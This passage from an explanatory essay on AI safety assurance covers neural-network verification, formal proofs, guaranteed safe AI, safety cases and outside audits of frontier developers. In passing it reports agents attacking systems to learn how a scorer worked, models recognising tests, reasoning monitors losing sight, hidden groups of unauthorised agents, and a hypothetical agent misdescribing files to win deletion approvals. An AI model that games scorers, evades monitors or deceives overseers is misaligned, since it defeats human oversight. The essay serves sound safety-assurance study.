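- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is again at most 1.

The maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds. If the property had been that *y* never exceeds 0.9, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

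Case splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. A unit is undecided if its input is negative for some members of the set and positive for others. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so *n* of them can produce 2ⁿ. Ten undecided units can produce up to 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, such as the one in which both units in the small network are positive, but the verifier still has to rule them out.

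Modern verifiers try to avoid splitting by replacing each unit with a straight line that never lies below it. For *z* between −1 and 1,

ReLU(*z*) ≤ (*z* + 1)/2.

Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which gives the exact maximum without any splitting. In a larger network, the lines usually leave a gap between the computed bound and the true maximum. The verifier then splits a few undecided units and recomputes the bounds for each case.

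### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Before *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only about 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. *Reluplex* verified networks with 300 ReLU units from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had replaced the system's table of advice, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, with 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scored five possible instructions.

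For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the system would never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved a different property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the remaining four. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million case splits. The splits were a tiny fraction of the possible cases, because splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

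They also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. For problems of this type, a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one or rules one out in every case. The result describes the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify, as most of the ACAS Xu networks were.

The same networks are now one of the standard benchmarks in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting. It solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months by having Anthropic's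 Claude Code write the program.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,000 | The advice is right over a range of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers in the 2026 competition | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | A photograph keeps its label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them |
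| Frontier model | Billions or trillions | No agreed formal statement |

A model with a trillion parameters is more than 7,000 times as large as VGG-16, and other differences make it harder still to verify. A VGG-16 problem concerns one photograph and a single run of the network, whereas an agent runs its network thousands of times in a session, and each run depends on the words and tool results before it. Most frontier models are also transformers, whose operations are more complicated than those of the networks above. The vision transformer problems use networks with only two or three layers so that verification is possible at all.

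In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They studied the effect of slightly changing the numbers that represent the input words. In most of their tests, the largest changes were 3–7% of the change needed to turn one word into its nearest neighbour, so a guarantee of this kind does not cover replacing a single word, let alone rewriting a request. For results that span the model's full depth, they also estimated one source of error by sampling and added a safety margin, so these results depend partly on tests.

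The method was more useful for checking an explanation. Earlier researchers had given the same label to two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each word. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that very small changes would not alter which word each head draws on most. They succeeded for one head on all 60 prompts. The other head drew most on the expected word in 36 prompts before any change, but they could prove that this would hold in only one prompt.

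Verifiers also contain errors. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the tool with the most problems, an early version with a bug in its output, did so 955 times. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An assessor who receives a proof about a network should therefore ask for a version that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require such proofs from competitors.

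### Writing "no serious harm" as a property

Faster verifiers would solve only part of the storage company's problem. A verifier can only check properties stated mathematically, and nobody knows how to state "causes no serious harm" as a mathematical property of text or actions.

Image problems avoid this difficulty because the property requires only that a label stay the same, so nobody has to define a traffic sign. In ACAS Xu, the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which engineers can describe exactly. Even there, one property was wrong. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored instruction when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks but later concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

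Proving properties of text is much harder. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person and the world that the text does not contain, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to determine what it believes. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, may match people's judgement in ordinary conversations but fail once training rewards the model for avoiding those phrases.

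One set of problems in the competition concerns language. Its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, generated paraphrases, and represented each one by 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around each group of paraphrases. The verifier has to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the same label. The proof is valid for the box, but the box may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated and may contain points that correspond to sentences with a different meaning. The developer therefore still needs evidence that the box matches the meaning.

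The storage company can state precisely that "no delete command goes through without a matching approval on record", but not that "the agent never destroys anything the customer would have wanted to keep", because the second depends on what the customer wants.

### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever deletes a file without approval. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can guarantee an AI system's safety.

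To see why, suppose such a procedure existed for unapproved deletions. For any program *P* that cannot delete files, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes a file without approval. The new program is safe exactly when *P* runs forever, so the procedure could determine whether any such *P* eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, and the problem is no easier for programs that cannot delete files.

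This rules out a universal safety checker, but proofs about particular systems are still possible. For example, a program with no way to change files clearly will not delete one. A checker can also be right every time it returns "safe" if it may return "unknown" for difficult programs, as neural network verifiers do when they run out of time. Engineers can then reject any design for which the checker returns "unknown".

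A fixed network that reads a limited number of words has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle somebody could try them all. The main obstacle is that there are far too many to try in practice, rather than Rice's theorem. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that writes and runs its own programs, and the company can limit what those programs have access to.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

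An explanation of how a network works might let researchers prove something about its behavior on all inputs without trying each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

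There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could prove a network's accuracy by running it on every one. They then looked for a shorter proof by studying the network's parameters. They found that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4.

If this description were exact, a proof could check how the network ranks and copies the 64 numbers instead of checking every sequence. Because it is only approximate, the proof must also bound how much the rest of the network could interfere. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used the explanation to different degrees.

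| Strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network into three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how it ranks and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proof in the table needs about 67 million times fewer calculations than running every input, but it guarantees a much lower minimum accuracy. All three guarantees are true. The network is 99.92% accurate, and the shorter proofs fail to show this because they assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

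Suppose 100 unexplained parts of a network each push an output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the pushes mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that cannot show that they cancel has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key challenge for compact proofs. It gets worse as a network gains more parts, which is a serious problem for applying the method to frontier models.

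Compact proofs also strictly test explanations. The calculation uses the network's actual parameters and gives a valid bound for any network of that design, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the approach as a way to score explanations found by other methods. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one.

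The storage company could not use the results in the table even if the method worked on its agent. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors in 4.7% of cases, about 47,000 times the company's limit. The method also needs a precise definition of a correct answer, such as "the largest of four numbers", and the company has no such definition of a good decision about a customer's files.

Another approach is to extract what a network has learned and discard the network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same thing. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The user runs the program instead of the network, so any hidden faults in the network do not matter.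 The speaker calls this a toy example. There is no comparably short program to extract from an agent that interprets customers' requests.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of proof, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
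- **A verifier** proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For the storage company, the world model would describe what each command does to the file store and its backups. The specification could require that every file remain recoverable unless the customer has approved its deletion. Before the agent carried out a plan, the verifier would have to prove that the plan meets this requirement in every state of the file store that the world model allows. The company would not need to know how the agent arrived at the plan.

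Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan with *n* steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

For a 100-step plan to meet the company's limit of one failure in a million, *ε* must be no more than about one in 100 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the model on about 300 million steps and find no mistakes. This may be feasible for file operations, which are quick to test, but it would not be feasible for a model of how people respond to advice.

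In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that the proofs concern simplified models of the world, not the world itself. For example, engineers had guarantees that the onboard software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, would run as designed, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop its computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions of a complicated physical system well enough to derive strong guarantees about it.

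In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making generally capable AI safe.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be incomplete and still support a valid proof. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, engineers can rely on it without predicting the exact temperature. The post also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler, safer controller when they differ. Guarantees can cover short periods and expire unless the verifier renews them. The post argues that the programme deserves serious investment, but does not claim that it will succeed.

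A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that world models can be both cautious enough to be valid and precise enough to be useful. The commenter adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This second objection goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model still holds. The first objection is harder to answer, because a world model that allows for every possible effect of a piece of advice will prevent a chatbot from giving any.

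The disagreement therefore depends largely on the application. Engineers built the file store and can describe its commands exactly, and they already write safety specifications for aircraft controllers and robots. But they have no comparable description of human biology or of how a conversation affects someone's life.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They recommend relying on the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, or guards, that engineers can understand and verify. The storage company's approval program is a guard of this kind. It checks only what the agent tries to do, without verifying the agent itself.

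### Checking each output

Mathematicians can already rely on work from AI systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that its AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

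*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

A proof checker checks such a proof one step at a time and accepts a step only if a fixed rule of logic allows it, so it would reject a step where an agent made a mistake or tried to cheat. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code. People can inspect those lines without understanding the proof or the model that wrote it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses Fermat's theorem and that the proof does not rely on extra assumptions.

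A task is suitable for this kind of checking if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody can state exactly what counts as a correct output.
2. A simple, trusted program can decide whether an output is correct, using the output and any evidence supplied with it.
3. The output has no effect before it passes the check, and the AI system cannot tamper with the checker.
4. Rejecting an output does no serious harm.

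The second condition can hold for one answer to a question but not for the opposite answer. In the verification competition, the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it, but they had no such check when a tool reported that a property held. One tool, SobolBox, sometimes gave that answer after sampling the network's outputs and searching for extreme values. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. If a tool supplied a proof with its answer, people could check the proof instead of trusting the tool.

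The third condition matters especially for agents. In the Hugging Face breach, agents attacked other systems to learn how their automated scorer worked. A correct proof also doesn't show what else an agent did while writing it. The developer has to restrict the agent's access to everything outside the task.

Some software tasks meet the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from one programming language into another. The original program defines what the new one should do, and the AI system can supply a proof that the two behave alike. Such proofs are easier to produce for simple programs than for large ones, and a new program that behaves like the original would also reproduce its mistakes.

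How well the file agent meets them depends on the customer's request.

| Request | What a simple program can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete exact duplicates | An identical copy of each deleted file remains | Whether the customer needs both copies where they are |
| Delete invoices from before 2015 | The date stored with each file | Whether the file is an invoice and the date is right |
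| Clear out what I no longer need | Whether the customer approved each deletion | What the customer still needs |

Even the first check, if implemented carelessly, can let the agent delete every copy of a file. Suppose files A and B are identical, and the agent asks to delete each as a duplicate of the other. If the program checks both requests before carrying out either, both pass and the customer loses both files. The program has to check and delete each file as a single step, so that the second request fails once the first file is gone.

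For the second request, a guard would need to recognise an invoice, which probably requires another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard may need AI to detect other vehicles. The guard can then make mistakes that nobody has ruled out by proof, possibly on the same files that confuse the agent.

The third request fails the first condition, because no program can look up what the customer still needs. The company can ask the customer to approve a list, but a customer shown 500 file names may approve them all without reading them. The company could also have the approval program replace every deletion with a move to a recoverable bin. A simple program can check that each file arrived there intact, and the customer can restore any that the agent should have kept.

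## Combining the evidence into a safety case

The storage company has test sessions, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, a probe, and a proof about its approval program. None of these alone shows that at most one session in a million ends in an unauthorised deletion, so somebody has to judge what they show together. In a safety case, the company writes that judgement down as an argument that other people can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal beginnings to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Interest in safety cases for frontier models has grown since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

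A safety case starts from a top claim, which specifies the system, the use and the acceptable level of harm. Subclaims sit below it, along with an argument for why the top claim holds if they are all true. Evidence supports the lowest subclaims. For each step, the authors also record the objections that would defeat it, and engineers call these objections defeaters. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when a test session ends with a lost file. Others only remove the reason to believe it. If the company learns that its testers used nearly empty accounts, the agent may still be safe, but the clean test record is no longer good evidence of its safety.

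### A short case for the file agent

Suppose the company's top claim is that, for the next three months, at most one customer session in a million with this version of the agent will end in an unauthorised deletion. The claim covers only this version and period because a new model or a new kind of customer would make the evidence out of date.

The argument closes off the ways a file could be lost. If the agent can destroy files only through the approval program, and the program forwards only commands with a matching approval, then an unauthorised deletion needs an approval that the customer did not really give. The company decides that an approval does not count if the agent misdescribed the file, for example by calling the only copy a duplicate. The failure rate is then at most

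(rate of misdescribed requests) × (share of them that the monitor misses).

A rate of one in 100,000 sessions and a monitor that misses 10% give one in a million.

| Subclaim | What it rests on | An objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can destroy files only through the approval program | Limits to its permissions | It can overwrite a file with a blank page |
| The program forwards no delete command without a matching approval | Proof | It matches files by name, and two files share a name |
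| The agent misdescribes a file in at most 1 session in 100,000 | Tests | The test accounts were nearly empty |
| The monitor stops at least 90% of misdescribed requests | Written reasoning, and tests of the monitor | The agent can misdescribe a file without writing anything suspicious |
| The agent behaves in use as it does in tests | Internal evidence, such as a probe for awareness of being tested | The probe misses some forms of awareness |

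Splitting the claim reduces the testing needed for 95% confidence from 3 million clean sessions to about 300,000, plus a test in which the monitor catches 29 misdescribed requests out of 29. The combined result keeps the 95% confidence because, if the true failure rate is above the limit, at least one of the two figures must be worse than the company claims, and the test of that figure would wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. Realistic misdescribed requests may be harder to obtain than the 300,000 sessions.

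One false subclaim can invalidate the safety case. If the agent can overwrite customers' files, customers can lose them even if the other four subclaims are true.

Real cases have the same structure but many more branches. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, several with their own subclaims, and a section on limitations lists ways the claims could fail. One of the eight is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the company has thought of the ways harm could happen. Every safety case depends on a claim like this, and no test can fully support it, because people can't test for dangers they haven't thought of.

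### Unable, prevented or unwilling

Developers mostly use three arguments in safety cases for frontier models, often in combination. They argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it can be trusted not to try.

An inability argument needs capability tests that the model fails even when evaluators have drawn out its best performance. It works well when the model's capabilities fall far short of those needed to cause the harm. If an attack would take an expert a month and the model regularly fails at tasks that take an expert an hour, a few errors in the tests hardly matter. This gap shrinks as models improve.

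Anthropic's safety cases show the change. Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. The first two of its three key claims were that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks and weak at deception, although the company lacked high confidence that it had drawn out the model's full ability to deceive. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 starts with what earlier models and training incentives would lead one to expect, then turns to tests of the model's alignment. Its third argument is a narrower claim of inability, that the model could not undermine those tests.

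Evaluators are also running out of tasks that models fail. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite take a person 16 hours or longer, and that METR considered its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview unstable for that reason. If a model tried each of those five tasks once and failed them all, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

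A developer that argues its system is safe because it is unable to cause harm should state how long that argument will hold. METR (2026) reported in June that agents inside AI companies could not hide a large group of unauthorised agents from an active investigation, but expected robust groups of this kind to become substantially more plausible within months.

The storage company can't argue that its model is unable to delete files, because it gave the model a tool for deleting them. But it can take away permissions, which restricts even a capable model until the model finds a way around the restriction. The company therefore has to test the restriction again when it installs a more capable model.

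In the argument from safeguards, the developer assumes that the model may try to cause harm. Testers make a model attempt harm, or attempt it themselves, and measure how often the safeguards stop the attempt. This argument is attractive while interpretability is immature because the developer does not need to explain the model's motives. The result depends on how well the testers imitate a hostile model, and a more capable model may find attacks they missed. If the safeguards include monitoring the model's written reasoning, the decline in monitorability seen in GPT-6 Astra weakens this argument too.

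Of the three arguments, trust depends most on explanation. Tests alone cannot justify it, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The developer can add records of how it trained the model, experience with similar models and audits of the model's activations. However, AI agents running such audits usually missed even a planted motive. Trust is the only argument that does not require the model to be too weak to perform dangerous tasks or get around its safeguards. Developers therefore depend on it more as capabilities grow, although its evidence is the hardest to obtain.

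### What doubt about the argument does to the number

The storage company's argument gives a rate of one in a million if its assumptions hold. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of them is false, for instance because the agent has another way to destroy files, and that the true rate would then be one in 1,000. The expected rate is

0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 51/1,000,000.

At one million sessions a day, the company should expect about 51 unauthorised deletions a day instead of one, averaged over the possibilities that the assumption is true or false. Fifty of the 51 come from the 5% chance that it is false, and these would remain even if further testing reduced the rate of one in a million to zero. To reduce the 50 to one, the company would have to reduce its doubt about the assumption from 5% to 0.1%.

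The company would see either about one deletion a day or about 1,000, not a steady 51. Because these two rates are so far apart, the assumption is easier to check than the rate itself. In 10,000 real sessions, there would be about ten deletions if the assumption were false and almost certainly none if it were true. The 5% chance that the assumption is false is harder to justify. It usually comes from someone's judgement, because nobody has a large record of how often similar assumptions turned out to be false.

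A second calculation concerns checks that overlap. Suppose that two checks each miss 1% of failures. If they miss failures independently, both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a kind of file name that confuses both. Both checks then miss those failures, which make up 0.5% of the total. They also miss a few others together by coincidence, about 0.0025% of the total. Together they miss

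0.005 + 0.000025 ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many as if they were independent. One check alone would miss 1 in 100, so the second check only halves the number of misses. A third check with the same weakness would barely help.

In its August case, Anthropic relies on a combination of this kind to conclude that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Of the four supporting subclaims, two are that such misalignment is unlikely and two are that it is only somewhat unlikely. Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they fail independently. Good experience with earlier models and good results for new ones might both come from models recognising their tests. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This is another overlapping check, since the review would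 be least reliable if Claude were misaligned, which is the situation the assessment is supposed to rule out.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most safety cases for frontier models begin after training, when the developer wants to release the model, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues say that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument for its safety.

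A case of the older kind would cover decisions a developer makes before there is a model to test. Feakins and colleagues mention changing the training data or methods to limit dangerous knowledge. They also want managers to consider the risks of a new architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI faced such a choice with the recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. For the storage company, the equivalent would be deciding during design whether the agent needs to be able to delete files at all.

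Engineers can calculate how a thicker blade changes the stress in an aircraft engine, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Careful decisions during development are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than for an engine, though training records can still reveal mistakes such as accidentally penalising the model's written reasoning.

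Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how some of the cases are built. In one published template, evidence is linked to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two. The storage company would make the same mistake if it wrote "the agent is safe" and attached 10,000 clean sessions. It would still need to explain why those sessions resemble customers' use, which is where the reasoning is most likely to fail. Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, because the method exists to let developers argue from their own circumstances and change the argument as those circumstances change.

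Their underlying worry is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. Engineers intend the method to work that way, but the reply does not show that a developer in a hurry to release a model would follow it. A team whose job is to produce a case for release has a reason to look for supporting evidence first. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

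A review that METR published in May 2026 illustrates the value of the method. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish it. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

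METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report. But METR could not have found the miscounted answer from a bare statement that the risk was very low. A written argument lets people find errors like this, provided that somebody outside the company looks for them.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands the case

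A safety case helps a decision-maker only if that person understands it. A good safety case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, because nobody could write one without that understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that it is no longer reliable evidence. Developers release systems under growing time pressure, and AI tools can now write documents that look coherent even when no person understands the argument.

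Their proposal, from August, has two parts. The first is a document called an Understanding Basis, which justifies the case more fully than usual. It shows that the argument is coherent, that it is based on facts, and that it agrees with outside sources or explains why it doesn't. It also lists the "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that everyone knows to be false but that may be true enough for the decision. For instance, the storage company's calculations assume that sessions are independent. This is never exactly true, so the company would have to explain why the inaccuracy doesn't matter.

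In the second part, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make this decision and backs the claim with evidence. The statement covers the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. For each of these four subjects, the decision-maker must be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise, which gives 20 combinations to test. The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether it matters.

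An assessor could ask the storage company's manager what would happen to the failure rate if half of all customers had full accounts. A manager who had only read the summary might repeat that the rate is one in a million, while one who understood the safety case would answer that the tests hardly covered full accounts, so the figure might not apply.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They considered the risk that the agent was scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Working through the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also designed tests of decision-makers' understanding but did not try them on any decision-makers. The trial therefore suggests that the method can improve a safety case, but it does not show whether the tests can distinguish managers who understand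 the case from those who have rehearsed the answers.

The exercise also showed that a company building a product on another firm's frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in the safety case for its product. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available to customers. Without one, a storage company that used another firm's model would have to treat much of the model's training as unknown.

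### Four levels of outside review

A reader outside the company also needs to know whether the evidence in a safety case is accurate and complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims, using secure access to non-public information. It calls for audits to cover the whole company, including its use of unreleased models, because a model can cause harm through internal use alone.

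Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the most that current practice achieves. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
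- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Audits at the levels available today can't rule out that a company deliberately misled its auditors. Auditors can still find weak arguments, inconsistent figures and overconfident summaries, all of which occur in honest companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* has staff of METR and Apollo Research among its co-authors, and both organisations already evaluate frontier models and would probably gain work if developers adopted the proposal. The paper also calls for an official body to oversee auditors, and for new ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

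An audit can quickly go out of date because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The three-month limit on the storage company's top claim serves the same purpose.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, on varying terms. For *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review from October 2026, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review or removed any part of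 it, but made no redactions.

METR's next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

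METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark calculation gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

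The August report had given the public a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

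The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two and the uncertainty is large. But Anthropic left out the objection it had recorded in private. This mattered because the company's safety policy set an early warning threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, a conclusion that readers of the public version had no way to reach.

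They cannot fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

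The access also had gaps. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. A summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), reports that the contract had included a check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between uses, and that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. The assessment had some features of AAL-2, such as access to extensive non-public data, but Anthropic controlled part of what METR saw and most of what it could publish.

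The lighter review in October had no redactions, and the deeper one in November had many. Some of this difference is expected, because deeper access produces findings that a company is less willing to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

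Delays in publication, like redactions, can make it harder to act on a review in time. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the earlier rate, they advanced as much in those 16 weeks as they previously did in 32.

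## Deciding whether to deploy on incomplete evidence

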